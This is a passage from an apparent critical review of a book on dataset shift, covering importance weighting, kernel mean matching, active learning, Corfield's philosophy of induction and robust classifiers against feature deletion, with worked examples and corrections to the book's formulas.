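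Kanamori and Shimodaira therefore consider weights of the form w(x)^λ, with λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 every example counts equally, and λ = 1 gives the full weights. Smaller exponents accept some bias in return for less variance. To choose one, they minimize an information criterion that Shimodaira derived in 2000:

IC = −2 Σ w(x_i) log p(y_i|x_i, θ̂) + 2 tr(K₀H₀⁻¹).

Here θ̂ is the estimate for the exponent being considered. The first term measures how badly that estimate fits the training data, always using the full weights. It is too low because the same examples were used to fit the model. The second term corrects for this, using matrices K₀ and H₀ built from the slopes and curvature of the loss. Dividing the criterion by 2n gives an estimate of the expected test loss whose bias shrinks faster than 1/n. With no shift and a correct model, the criterion reduces to the Akaike information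 criterion.

For the 100 examples in their illustration, the criterion was lowest at λ = 0.56. We can check that choice because the distributions are stated. The last two columns of the table show how much each source of error adds to the mean squared test error of the best line, using a large-sample approximation for the noise in y.

| Exponent λ | Line with unlimited data | Effective size of 100 examples | Added error from bias | Added error from noise |
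|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | y = 0.50x − 0.25 | 100 | 0.1987 | 0.0021 |
| 0.56 | y = −0.59x | 58 | 0.0018 | 0.0029 |
| 1 | y = −0.73x | 42 | 0 | 0.0038 |

On average, the full weights (an exponent of 1) would do slightly better here than an exponent of 0.56. The criterion is estimated from 100 noisy examples, so a different sample would probably lead to a different exponent. But choosing between 0.56 and 1 matters much less than deciding whether to weight at all, and a student who repeats the experiment with several random samples will see both effects.

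### Estimating error for the inputs at hand

The criterion in chapter 6 is accurate on average over all the training sets one might have drawn. In chapter 7, Sugiyama, Rubens and Müller object that the learner has only one training set and can see its inputs. A model that is better on average may be worse for those particular inputs, so they treat the inputs as fixed and average only over the noise in the outputs.

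Their model is a sum of fixed functions, f̂(x) = Σ_j α_j φ_j(x), and U is the matrix of averages of φ_j(x)φ_k(x) under the test distribution. Apart from terms that are the same for every model, the squared test error of an estimate α̂ is

α̂ᵀUα̂ − 2α̂ᵀUα*,

where α* gives the best approximation for the test inputs. Only α* is unknown. Sugiyama and colleagues replace it with α̃, the estimate from fully weighted least squares. But α̃ and α̂ come from the same noisy outputs, so they tend to err together, which makes the error look too small. The expected size of this effect is 2σ² tr(ULL̃ᵀ), where σ² is the noise variance and L and L̃ are the matrices that turn the outputs into α̂ and α̃. Adding an estimate of it gives their criterion, the *importance-weighted subspace information criterion*.

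The new criterion's advantage depends on the model being nearly right. If δ is the size of the part of the true function that the model can't represent, then for fixed inputs the new criterion's bias is of order δ/√n, while the bias of chapter 6's criterion is of order 1/√n even when δ is small. But chapter 6's criterion applies to many kinds of models and losses, and the new one is mainly for linear regression.

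A more general alternative is importance-weighted cross-validation. It leaves out each example in turn, fits the model to the rest, and averages

w(x_i) (f̂₋ᵢ(x_i) − y_i)²,

where f̂₋ᵢ is the fit without example i. The book's formulas for this method omit w(x_i), which turns them into ordinary cross-validation and gives an estimate of the error on the training distribution. Students should also correct the chapter's definition of an inner product, which prints the integral of (f − g)² where it needs the integral of fg.

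The main experiment fits a straight line to sinc(x), a damped wave. The training inputs follow N(1, 0.5²) and the test inputs N(2, 0.25²). Each method chooses λ from 0, 0.1, …, 1, and the table gives the average test error over 30,000 repetitions.

| Training examples | Chapter 7's criterion | Chapter 6's criterion | Weighted cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.120 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| 100 | 0.086 | 0.090 | 0.086 |
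| 200 | 0.073 | 0.075 | 0.074 |

These figures must exclude the noise, because its stated variance of 0.25 is larger than any of them. Sugiyama and colleagues call their criterion significantly better than the others, particularly for small samples. With 50 examples, it gave an error 11% lower than chapter 6's criterion did, but less than 2% lower than weighted cross-validation did. With 100 or 200 examples, the difference from cross-validation was not significant in their test. Since cross-validation works with any model and loss, these results give little reason to prefer the specialized criterion outside small linear problems.

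In the experiment, Sugiyama and colleagues estimated the weights from 1,000 unlabeled test inputs with KLIEP, the Kullback-Leibler importance estimation procedure, rather than using the true weights. *Learning under Differing Training and Test Distributions* (Bickel, 2009) describes the weight function as a sum of kernels centered on the test inputs, with nonnegative coefficients. KLIEP chooses the coefficients that maximize the average logarithm of the weight over the test inputs, while keeping the average weight over the training inputs equal to 1. Without that constraint, making every weight larger would increase the average logarithm indefinitely.

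### When the learner causes the shift

In *active learning*, the learner chooses which inputs to have labeled. A chemist who can run only 100 experiments might choose unusual compounds because their results are the most informative. The training inputs then differ from those the model is later used on, so active learning deliberately creates covariate shift. The training distribution is known because the learner chose it.

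Kanamori and Shimodaira look for the best distribution to choose. If the learner then uses the full weights, the part of the expected loss that depends on its choice is proportional to

∫ p_te(x)² A(x) / p_tr(x) dx,

where A(x) measures how much a label at x can disturb the fit. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the integral is smallest when p_tr(x) is proportional to p_te(x)√A(x). For linear regression,

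A(x) = xᵀH⁻¹x (1 + (g(x) − xᵀθ*)²/σ²),

where H is the average of xxᵀ over the test inputs, g is the true function and θ* is the best parameter. The learner should therefore take more labels at inputs that are extreme for the test distribution, and more where the model is wrong.

Suppose the test inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the true function is a straight line. The vector x then consists of a constant 1 and the input, and A(x) is 1 + 3x². The best training density is twice as high at the ends as in the middle, but it lowers the integral by only 5%, from 2 to about 1.9. A classical design for fitting a line takes half the labels at −1 and half at 1. With no labels in between, it can't reveal whether the true function is curved. Kanamori and Shimodaira write that this design worked badly for a misspecified model in their simulations, but the simulations they print don't include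 it.

Because A(x) depends on the unknown function, the learner needs some labels first. In one simulation, the learner fits a quadratic to a function with an added cubic term. It gets labels for 30 inputs from the test distribution, uses them to choose a distribution for the next 70, and fits the model with weights. Ordinary least squares on 100 inputs from the test distribution did better when the model was almost correct, but active learning did better once the misfit passed a small threshold, about 0.005 on the chapter's measure.

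There are also problems where choosing the inputs can't help. Suppose the regression function is known and the only unknown is the noise variance, which is the same everywhere. Every input is then equally informative, so drawing inputs from a distribution other than the test distribution and then weighting them only reduces the effective sample size.

Sugiyama and colleagues use a simpler rule called ALICE. For any proposed set of inputs, they compute tr(ULLᵀ), where L is now the matrix for fully weighted least squares. Multiplied by σ², this is the variance of the fitted function at the test inputs. The calculation needs no labels. ALICE ignores bias, and they justify this by showing that the part of the bias that depends on the inputs becomes negligible when the model is nearly correct.

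They test the rule on a similar problem, with test inputs from N(0.2, 0.4²) and 100 labels. The training inputs come from a Gaussian with the same mean, and each method chooses a width between 0.8 and 2.5 times that of the test distribution. Passive learning instead draws its training inputs from the test distribution. The table gives the average squared error in thousandths, excluding noise.

| Model error δ | ALICE | Chapter 6's method | Older variance rule, no weights | Passive learning |
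|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | 3.09 | 1.31 | 3.11 |
| 0.005 | 2.10 | 3.13 | 2.53 | 3.14 |
| 0.05 | 4.61 | 5.95 | 124 | 6.01 |

The older rule is the best choice for a correct model and a disaster for one that is slightly wrong. It gains by spreading the inputs widely, but without weights the fit then follows the curve far from where the test inputs are. If the training inputs are 2.5 times as spread out as the test inputs, a cubic term with δ = 0.05 gives the fitted quadratic the wrong slope, and this alone adds about 0.10 to the squared error. (The chapter's definition of the cubic term includes δ twice. The results fit a single factor.)

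ALICE's error was about a third lower than passive learning's in the first two rows and 23% lower in the last. Sugiyama and colleagues also say that chapter 6's method consistently outperformed passive learning, but the differences in the table are 1% or less, well within the random variation over 1,000 runs.

Active learning also complicates the choice of model. Choosing good inputs requires knowing which model will be fitted, but choosing a model requires labels. A learner that alternates between the two may collect most of its labels for a model that it later drops. Sugiyama and colleagues choose inputs that minimize the average of the ALICE criterion over all candidate models. In an experiment with three candidate exponents and 100 labels, this gave an error of 5.12 thousandths, compared with 5.57 for alternating, 5.65 for committing to a random model at the start, and 5.92 for passive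 learning. With 250 labels, committing at the start did slightly worse than passive learning.

### Matching the average features

Outside active learning, the two input densities are usually unknown. Estimating both and dividing can give inaccurate weights where the training density is low, because a small error in estimating that density produces a large error in the weight. It is also more work than necessary, since the weights require only the ratio of the densities at the training points.

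The method in chapter 8, *kernel mean matching*, goes directly to the weights. Let Φ(x) be a list of features of x. The method chooses weights β_i for the training inputs to minimize

‖(1/n_tr) Σ_i β_i Φ(x_i^tr) − (1/n_te) Σ_j Φ(x_j^te)‖²

subject to 0 ≤ β_i ≤ B and |(1/n_tr) Σ_i β_i − 1| ≤ ε.

The weights should bring the weighted average of the training features as close as possible to the plain average of the test features. The limit B stops any one example from dominating, and the other constraint keeps the average weight near 1.

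In the mail stream from the first section, the only feature is whether a message contains a link. Half of the old messages have links, compared with 20% of the new ones under covariate shift. If messages of the same kind share a weight and the average weight is exactly 1, the solution gives the true ratios, 0.4 for messages with links and 1.6 for the rest.

With a continuous input, matching a few averages would leave many possible answers. Gretton and colleagues therefore use a kernel, which stands for a very large, often infinite, list of features. Expanding the square leaves only inner products of features, which the kernel supplies. The problem becomes a quadratic program:

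minimize ½ βᵀKβ − κᵀβ,

where K_ij = k(x_i^tr, x_j^tr) and κ_i = (n_tr/n_te) Σ_j k(x_i^tr, x_j^te). A training point with many test points nearby has a large κ_i and tends to get a large weight. Training points close to each other share the weight through K. For a *universal* kernel, such as the Gaussian kernel on a bounded range, no two distributions have the same average features. With unlimited data and a test distribution that the training data cover, the only solution is then the true ratio.

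For finite samples the guarantee is weaker. Gretton and colleagues prove that the true weights make the two averages agree to within a constant times √(B²/n_tr + 1/n_te), where B is the largest value of the ratio. This doesn't prove that weights which make the averages agree are close to the true ones. The number of inputs does not appear in the bound, but B can grow exponentially with it. If B rises from 2 to 20, keeping the first term the same size takes 100 times as many training examples.

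The experiments use B = 1,000 and ε = (√n_tr − 1)/√n_tr. With 100 training points, ε is 0.9, so the average weight may lie between 0.1 and 1.9, which is hardly a constraint. Gretton and colleagues write that the method will typically use only a fraction 1/B of the points. But 1/B is a minimum, because if the weights average 1 and none exceeds B, at least that fraction of the points must have weights above zero.

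### When kernel mean matching helped

In chapter 6's cubic example, kernel mean matching had a lower average error over 100 trials than either the true density ratio or Shimodaira's criterion. It can beat the true ratio because it matches the test inputs actually drawn.

Gretton and colleagues then study a breast cancer dataset with 699 cases, from which they draw biased training samples. They vary C, which sets how heavily a support vector machine penalizes training errors relative to roughness in its boundary. When C was very small, the unweighted classifier sometimes did little better than chance, and weighting brought its error close to the lowest error at any setting. When C was 1 or 10, the unweighted classifier already worked well, and weighting had no consistent effect and often made the results slightly worse.

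A broader comparison covers 18 combinations of dataset and selection scheme, with each learner's settings chosen by cross-validation. On average error, kernel mean matching beat no weighting in 7 of them, tied in 3 and lost in 8. Its largest gains included a drop in normalized error from 0.32 to 0.11 on a dataset of computer performance, and a drop in error rate from 15% to 8% in telling handwritten 3s from 9s. On a small dataset about surgery patients, the error rate rose from 27% to 33%. Weights from the true selection probabilities did only a little better, with 10 wins and 8 losses, so poor estimates of the weights can't fully explain the mixed results.

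These results are much less favorable than those Huang and four colleagues had published, in which kernel mean matching always improved on unweighted training. All five also worked on chapter 8. They now attribute the earlier success to settings that made the fitted functions too simple, and say they don't yet know which properties of a dataset make weighting useful. This candor makes the chapter good for teaching. A student can compare the two tables and see how much a correction's apparent value depends on the baseline.

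Gretton and colleagues still see a use for the method when there is a good reason to choose a simple model, such as ease of interpretation or too little data for cross-validation. Their example is cancer diagnosis from gene activity, with few patients but thousands of measurements for each. They used a linear classifier throughout.

| Training and test data | Error without weights | Error with kernel mean matching |
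|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, one study with a biased training sample | 40% | 8.3% |
| Breast cancer, West to Gruvberger | 8.6% | 5.2% |
| Breast cancer, Gruvberger to West | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Prostate cancer, Welsh to Dhanasekaran | 26% | 17% |
| Prostate cancer, Dhanasekaran to Welsh | 3% | 9% |

The names refer to the research groups that collected the data. The large gain in the first row comes from a sample selected by diagnosis, which kept 85% of the normal tissues and 15% of the tumors. This selection produces prior probability shift, for which weights based on x have no general justification. They can still help when x nearly determines y, because examples of the rarer class then receive larger weights. In the last row, weighting tripled a low error rate, and nobody could have detected this without labels from the second laboratory.

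The weights also make it harder to choose a model's settings. One can compute them once and use them in every round of cross-validation, or compute them separately for each part of the data. Computing them separately in tenfold cross-validation requires 21 sets of weights, with ten for fitting, ten for scoring and one for the final model.

### Telling training inputs from test inputs

In chapter 9, Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer get the weights from an ordinary classifier. Put the training and test inputs into one pool and train a classifier to predict which of the two samples an input came from. By Bayes' rule,

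P(test|x) / P(train|x) = n_te p_te(x) / (n_tr p_tr(x)),

and therefore

w(x) = (n_tr / n_te) × P(test|x) / P(train|x).

If the training and test samples are the same size, an output of 0.75 for "test" gives a weight of 0.75/0.25 = 3. If there were four times as many training inputs as test inputs, the same output would give a weight of 12. The outputs have to be accurate probabilities, because a classifier can correctly identify which sample is more likely and still give bad weights. Ben-David uses the same classification task to measure the distance between two sets of inputs.

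Estimating the ratio still requires an assumption about its form. In the cubic example, log w(x) is quadratic in x, so logistic regression with x and x² as inputs can represent the true weights exactly. With x alone, the estimated weights could only rise or only fall as x increases, but the true weight peaks at x = −0.28.

The usual procedure has two stages, which estimate the weights and then train the target classifier. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer argue that this cannot generally find the best combination, and they fit both at once. Let v be the parameters of the classifier that separates the samples and u those of the target classifier. They minimize

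(n_tr/n_te) Σ_train exp(−vᵀx_i) ℓ(y_i uᵀx_i) + Σ_all log(1 + exp(−σ_i vᵀx_i)) + penalties on the size of u and v,

where σ_i is 1 for a training input and −1 for a test input, and ℓ is the target classifier's loss. The first sum is the weighted training loss. The second measures how well v separates the samples.

The joint problem is convex if ℓ is the exponential loss e^(−z), so any local minimum is also a global one. It is not convex with the more common logistic loss. Fitting both together also has a drawback that they don't discuss. Because the weights multiply the losses, the learner can reduce the first sum by giving less weight to examples that the target classifier gets wrong, even if such inputs are common in the test data. Only the second sum and the penalties limit this.

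If training and test inputs don't overlap, a sufficiently flexible classifier separates them perfectly and every training weight goes to zero. Only the penalty on u then determines the target classifier. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer consider this the right result, since the training sample contains no information about the test inputs.

### Spam, papers and land mines

The three experiments use data with real differences between training and test. The spam filter learns from 1,000 emails from various sources and has to work on the inboxes of nine users. The paper classifier learns to tell machine learning papers from networking papers in the Cora computer science collection, training on 812 papers from before 1996 and predicting for 1,285 later ones. The land mine detector learns from radar images of one minefield and has to work on another, and the experiment repeats this for 812 ordered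 pairs of 29 fields.

The measure is AUC, the probability that the classifier gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Chapter 9 reports the gains for spam and Cora as reductions in 1 − AUC, which makes them look large because the unweighted classifiers were already nearly perfect. The table restates the best reported gains in terms of wrongly ordered pairs. The figures are approximate because each baseline is an average over different numbers of test inputs.

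| Task | AUC without weights | Best gain | Wrongly ordered pairs per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, nine users | 0.994 | 1 − AUC falls by 30% | 6 → about 4 |
| Cora papers | 0.998 | 1 − AUC falls by 15% | 2 → about 1.7 |
| Minefields | 0.64 | AUC rises by at most about 0.006 | 360 → about 354 |

The spam filter's improvement might matter to a user who gets a lot of mail. The minefield gain is statistically significant because it is an average over about 800 pairs, but a detector with an AUC of 0.646 is no more usable than one with an AUC of 0.64.

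Kernel mean matching did about as well as the chapter's own methods on spam and was among the best on minefields. On the Cora papers, it performed so far below the unweighted baseline that Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer left it off the graph. Estimating the two densities separately did not beat the baseline on spam. This approach is the closest to the one Ben-David criticizes.

On the minefield data, the joint method did better with exponential loss than with logistic loss. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer suspect that the logistic version got stuck in local optima. Bickel later added a two-stage method with exponential loss, which did better than the logistic methods and only slightly worse than the joint exponential method. Two-stage logistic regression has no local optima and also did worse, so the choice of loss probably explains more of the difference than the joint fit does.

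The experiments tuned all of the methods with data that a practitioner may lack. Each method has settings for regularization strength, and ordinary cross-validation on the training data evaluates them on the wrong distribution. To choose these settings, the spam experiment used labeled mail from an additional user, and the minefield experiment used four of the 812 pairs with their labels. For Cora, the researchers trained on papers from before 1995 and tuned on those from 1995, which assumes that the next shift will resemble the last one.

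Kernel mean matching is especially hard to tune because it produces weights only for the training points, not a function that can be evaluated on held-out inputs. Bickel derives such a function by showing that the method approximates a support vector machine that separates training from test inputs. This result also shows that kernel mean matching can give a training example a weight of exactly zero, whereas the logistic weights are always positive.

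Two-stage logistic regression avoids the problem. Without any test labels, one can choose the first stage's settings by how well it predicts whether a held-out input came from the training or the test sample, and then choose the second stage's by weighted cross-validation. Bickel concludes that the two-stage version may in some cases be the most useful in practice, although it performs marginally worse. It works with almost any target classifier, and it is the easiest of the book's methods for students to program.

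Recent theory still uses the density ratio, though sometimes in a more general form. Under factorizable joint shift, the subject of the 2026 work described earlier, a ratio for the inputs alone is not enough. Stavropoulos's 2026 bound on test error, however, does not use the ratio.

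## Background knowledge as the basis for transfer: Corfield and Globerson

The weighting methods require p(y|x) to be the same in training and test. Unlabeled test inputs can't show whether it is, so anyone who relies on this needs some other reason to believe it. In *Projection and Projectability*, the book's second chapter, Corfield treats dataset shift as a case of the problem of induction, the question of what justifies expecting a pattern in past observations to continue. Philosophers call extending a pattern to new times and places *projection*. Corfield argues that projection always depends on background knowledge, and he asks how to put such knowledge into a learning algorithm.

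### The choice of variables

Whether a problem counts as covariate shift depends partly on which variables someone recorded. The people who assembled the MNIST digits centered and resized the images, but did not keep a record of when, where, by whom or with what pen each digit was written. Corfield says that if the inputs included enough of this information, all learning would involve covariate shift.

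In the mail stream, the prior probability shift lowered the probability of spam given a link from 0.80 to 0.50. If the year is also an input, one fixed function gives 0.80 for a link in the old year and 0.50 for a link in the new one. Only the distribution of years has changed, so this is now covariate shift. But the training mail contains no messages from the new year, so the importance weights are undefined for that year and adding the year as an input does not improve the filter.

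Removing a variable can also make a shift disappear. Suppose the top left pixel of a digit image is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images, but makes no difference to the classification. Corfield would ignore the pixel unless he suspected a relevant reason for the change. Importance weighting would waste data. If nothing else has changed, the weights are 0.25 for images with a dark corner and 4 for the rest, and the average squared weight is 3.25. A hundred weighted examples would then be about as informative as 31 unweighted ones.

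The corner pixel might change for a relevant reason, such as a new scanner that lightens corners and also thins the strokes of the digits. The pixel would still be useless for classification, but the change in it would be a sign that other pixels may have changed too.

Corfield points out that we would be much less confident about ignoring the variable if we saw the same numbers under meaningless names. Our confidence comes from knowing that handwritten digits rarely reach the corner of the image.

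The earlier example of deleting the link feature showed that making the training and test inputs look alike is not enough. Corfield also wants training inputs that a map places together to have similar values of p(y|x), and he wants to limit the maps a learner may consider. Ben-David has the same aims in searching for a shared representation.

Corfield also questions what it means to say that data come from a distribution. He recalls the statistician Peter Grünwald asking whether Tolstoy's writings come from one. For Bruno de Finetti, who held that probabilities only express beliefs, the relevant idea is *exchangeability*, meaning that the order of the cases carries no information. The training images may be exchangeable among themselves, and so may the test images, but the two sets together are not, because dark corners are concentrated in one of them. If the corner pixel is removed, all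 the images can be exchangeable together.

### The grue paradox

The philosopher Nelson Goodman posed his "new riddle of induction" in the 1950s. Suppose every emerald anyone observed before some time t was green. This seems to support the generalization that all emeralds are green.

A thing is *grue* if it is green and someone observes it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald observed so far is grue as well as green, so the observations that seem to support the generalization that all emeralds are green also seem to support the generalization that all emeralds are grue. But if the first is true, emeralds first observed after t will be green, and if the second is true, they will be blue.

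The definition only ties an object's color to the time when someone first observes it, so no emerald has to change color. In machine learning terms, the two rules have the same training error on any amount of data from before t but make opposite predictions afterwards. Ben-David's example of the hundredth decimal digit has the same structure.

Goodman answers the objection that "grue" is more complicated than "green" because its definition mentions a time. He introduces a second invented word, *bleen*, for things that are blue if first observed before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as grue if observed before t and bleen if observed later, so for that person "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time. The logical form of the statements therefore can't explain why we should prefer one to the other.

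Goodman answered that "green" is *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many successful predictions, while "grue" has no such record. Our vocabulary therefore contains a lot of background knowledge about which patterns continue.

Corfield thinks entrenchment is only part of the answer. Some generalizations that use invented words do hold for new cases. An "emeraphire" is an emerald if observed before t and a sapphire otherwise. All emeraphires are grue, because those observed before t are green and the rest are blue. Generalizations that use entrenched words can also fail. Every leaf observed from May to July may be green, but nobody expects all leaves to be green in November.

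### Natural kinds and causes

According to Corfield, we reject the grue hypothesis because we can't conceive of any connection between an emerald's color and the date when someone first sees it. Nothing we know about minerals and light makes that date relevant. Philosophers describe this kind of knowledge in terms of *natural kinds*, categories whose members necessarily share certain properties.

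Corfield imagines seeing an unfamiliar animal in an African rainforest. If it is suckling its young, he can infer a great deal about its anatomy and genetics, however strange its fur looks. If the first 20 animals of the species all have a bald patch, he would suspect a local skin disease before concluding that the whole species has the patch. The correlation is perfect in his sample, but he has a biological reason not to generalize from it.

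He also compares two generalizations, that all the coins in someone's pocket are silver and that all emeralds are green. The owner could easily add a copper coin, but nobody can make a blue emerald. A pattern that an intervention could easily break is a poor basis for prediction elsewhere. This is the idea behind Storkey's causal graphs.

The chapter's formal statement of causation needs correcting. It treats p(y|x) ≠ p(y|do(x)) as the sign that x causes y, where p(y|do(x)) is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for the distribution of y after someone sets x by intervention. The right test is whether p(y|do(x)) changes with x. A low barometer reading predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one, so p(y|x) and p(y|do(x)) differ without any causal effect. In a randomized trial of an effective drug, they are equal despite the causal effect.

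Corfield's most unusual example comes from mathematics. Euler knew that a polynomial is a product of factors that correspond to its zeros, and he guessed that the same was true of (sin x)/x:

(sin x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) …

The series for the left side starts 1 − x²/6. Comparing the x² terms gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, which is correct. The same guess fails for (tan x)/x, which becomes infinite at some points. Factoring therefore requires that the function never becomes infinite, but not that it has a finite number of zeros. To know how far a pattern extends, one has to find out which properties it depends on.

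### Four kinds of knowledge in algorithms

Machine learning usually needs simpler knowledge than this, and Corfield gives four examples of algorithms that include some.

- Inputs with the same label tend to form clusters, which is the assumption behind Hein's graph method. If the data form two interlocking crescents with one labeled point in each, such a method can give each crescent its own label, whereas an ordinary classifier would draw a straight line through both.
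- Small changes to an image leave its meaning alone. A digit is still the same digit after a slight shift, rotation or thickening, so one can add altered copies of the most informative training images.
- Losing a few features should not change the answer. A writing system would be a bad one if removing a single pixel turned one letter into another. Speech is less robust, since "nineteen" can easily sound like "ninety".
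- Some words play the same role in every kind of text, which is the basis of the pivot-word method that Ben-David's chapter cites.

Corfield says that frequentists developed all four ideas first. Unlike a Bayesian, a frequentist needs no prior distribution and may use any procedure that performs well over repeated samples. Bayesians had since produced versions of the first two ideas, but not yet of the last two. Corfield asks whether having to state knowledge as probabilities holds them back.

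Four examples are too few to settle this, and Corfield concedes that there is little evidence that any of the ideas cannot be expressed probabilistically. He suggests that frequentists may be more inventive because they have to find a new approach for each situation, whereas Bayesians prefer more general models. As a small test, he proposes finding Bayesian versions of the last two examples.

### Training against an adversary

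Globerson, Teo, Smola and Roweis describe the method behind the third example in chapter 10 of the collection by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues. They train a classifier to withstand the deletion of features, as when spammers stop using certain words or pixels in a camera stop working. Nobody knows in advance which features will be deleted, so they train for the worst case, in which an imaginary adversary who knows the classifier sets K features of each example to zero.

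The classifier is linear and predicts the sign of Σ_j w_j x_j. Labels y are 1 or −1, and [z]₊ means the larger of z and 0. The usual support vector machine minimizes a penalty on large weights plus C times the total *hinge loss*, [1 − y Σ_j w_j x_j]₊, which is positive unless the classifier is right by a margin of at least 1. The robust version is

min over w of { ½‖w‖² + C Σ_i max over D_i of [1 − y_i Σ_{j not in D_i} w_j x_ij]₊ },

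where D_i is the set of K features that the adversary deletes from example i.

The maximum seems hard to find. With 784 pixels and K = 50, there are more than 10⁷⁹ possible sets for every image. But the margin is a sum of separate contributions, y_i w_j x_ij, and deleting a feature removes only its own. The adversary does the most damage by deleting the K largest contributions, which only requires sorting them. (The chapter says that this choice minimizes the worst-case loss, where it should say that it produces the maximum.)

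Suppose a filter uses five words, and a spam message (y = 1) contains four of them.

| Word | Weight | In the message? | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 1.5 | yes | 1.5 |
| free | 0.6 | yes | 0.6 |
| click | 0.4 | yes | 0.4 |
| meeting | −0.3 | yes | −0.3 |
| invoice | −0.8 | no | 0 |

The margin is 2.2, so the ordinary loss is zero. With K = 2, the adversary deletes "prize" and "free", which lowers the margin to 0.1 and raises the loss to 0.9. If the first three weights were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, the full margin would still be 2.2, but the worst two deletions would leave a margin of 0.5, and the loss would be 0.5. Robust training therefore favors evidence spread over several words.

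Globerson and Roweis introduced the method in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), where they said the adversary deletes up to K features. The formulas in both versions require it to delete exactly K. With K = 5 in the example, the adversary would also have to delete "meeting", which would help the classifier. This rarely matters for email, because a message lacks most of the words in the vocabulary and the adversary can delete those absent words without helping the classifier.

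For any choice of deletions the loss is convex in w, and the maximum of convex functions is convex, so there are no false minima. To turn the problem into a single minimization, the chapter uses the fact that the sum of the K largest contributions c_j equals the smallest value of

K z + Σ_j v_j, subject to v_j ≥ 0 and z + v_j ≥ c_j.

In the example, z = 0.6 and v = 0.9 for "prize" give 2 × 0.6 + 0.9 = 2.1, the sum of the two largest contributions. The result is a standard quadratic program, but its size grows with the number of examples times the number of features, so the spam experiment would need over 800 million variables. For large problems, the chapter instead uses a method that alternates between running the adversary on every example and updating the weights, which took at most a few hundred rounds.

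The method does not extend easily to kernels, because deleting features changes the kernel itself, so its decision boundary stays flat. It also lets the adversary delete different features from each example, which is too pessimistic when the same features are always missing, as with a camera's dead pixels. Globerson and colleagues also consider a version where the deletions are the same for every example, but find no efficient way to solve it unless the number of possible deletions is small.

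The formula is also relevant to Corfield's test, because the idea has a probabilistic form. By the minimax theorem, minimizing the average loss under some probability distribution over deletions gives the same classifier. But that distribution comes from solving the adversary's problem, not from prior beliefs about which words spammers will drop.

### Digits with missing pixels

The digit experiment uses 12 pairs of MNIST digits for which an ordinary support vector machine had an error above 5%. Each classifier learned from 50 intact images of each digit. Globerson and colleagues then deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from each test image and averaged over 20 random samples of the data. As the number of missing pixels grew, the error of the robust classifier rose more slowly than that of the ordinary one. (The text says that error should "decrease" as features disappear, but means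 the opposite.)

By deleting 50 pixels, the adversary can make a five look like a three, or a nine like a seven. Random deletion is much less harmful, so the best K is smaller than the number of missing pixels. The best K was 25 for telling fours from sevens with 50 pixels missing.

The comparison somewhat favors the robust method, because Globerson and colleagues chose K using held-out images with the same number of missing pixels as the test images. To choose K this way, a practitioner would have to know roughly how many pixels will be missing.

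### The spam test

The spam experiment is more realistic because nobody removed features artificially. The data come from a 2006 contest and include 4,000 labeled training emails and 7,500 test emails from three other inboxes, with a vocabulary of 206,908 words.

| | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| Robust classifier, K = 14 | 86.63% | 94.03% |

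The robust classifier made about 1,000 errors instead of 1,710, and 1 − AUC also fell by about 40%.

The gain could come from robustness to the shift or from less overfitting. Globerson and Roweis had found that the method beat a support vector machine on a standard spam dataset even when nothing was deleted, but they trained on only 50 emails. Overfitting is a less likely explanation in the contest. In *A semi-supervised Spam mail detector*, Pfahringer reports that a support vector machine had a cross-validation error of 0.95% on the contest's 4,000 tuning emails but an error of 20.56% on a different mailbox, so almost all of the error on that mailbox was due to the change of mailbox.

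K is also hard to choose using the original mail alone. The error at K = 0 is already below 1%, so cross-validation would give little reason to pick another value. Globerson and colleagues chose K on a separate tuning set. Teo, Globerson and colleagues, in *Convex Learning with Invariances*, describe the contest's tuning set as 4,000 training and 2,500 test emails, and Pfahringer confirms that both parts had labels. So although the method doesn't need unlabeled test data, this experiment used labeled examples of a similar shift to choose K.

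Other researchers did better on the same task by using the unlabeled inboxes. The winning entry, which Junejo, Yousaf and Karim, in *A Two-Pass Statistical Approach for Automatic Personalized Spam Filtering*, describe, scores words by how much more often they occur in one class than in the other. It labels a user's inbox with these scores, recomputes the scores from its own labels, and classifies the inbox again. The entry had an average AUC of 95.39%, and better settings later raised this to 98.75%. (Junejo and colleagues also say that the training mail came from several users, while chapter 10 says that it came from one inbox.)

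Junejo and Karim, in *Automatic Personalized Spam Filtering through Significant Word Modeling*, raised the average to 98.94%. Their filter scored 96.10% even before any adaptation to the inboxes, above the robust classifier's 94.03%. The robust classifier did much better than an ordinary support vector machine, but that was a weak baseline for this task.

### What the method assumes, and what it costs

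The method assumes that each test case is an ordinary case from the training distribution that may have lost up to K features but kept its label. These deletions can change p(y|x), which covariate shift assumes is fixed. In the original mail stream, 20% of messages without links are spam. If spammers remove the links from half of the spam that has them, that share rises to 43%. Chapter 10 has "covariate shift" in its title and is in the part of the book on that subject, but the problem it solves is closer to Storkey's domain shift, because the intact message is the hidden variable and the deletions change how it appears.

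Guarding against missing features makes the classifier less accurate when none are missing. Suppose a diagnosis depends on five medical tests, each with a result of 1 or −1. One test is always right, and the other four are independently right 80% of the time. With plenty of data, an ordinary support vector machine uses only the perfect test and makes no errors. With K = 1, the adversary can always delete the perfect test, so giving it more weight than the others does not reduce the worst-case loss. The best solution weights all five equally.

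| | Error with all five tests | Error without the perfect test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 0% | 50% |
| Robust classifier, K = 1 | 2.7% | 10.4% |

Globerson and colleagues acknowledge that the method can do worse than an ordinary support vector machine when no features disappear or the training set is large. They recommend including K = 0 among the candidate values, which helps only if the validation data resemble the later test data.

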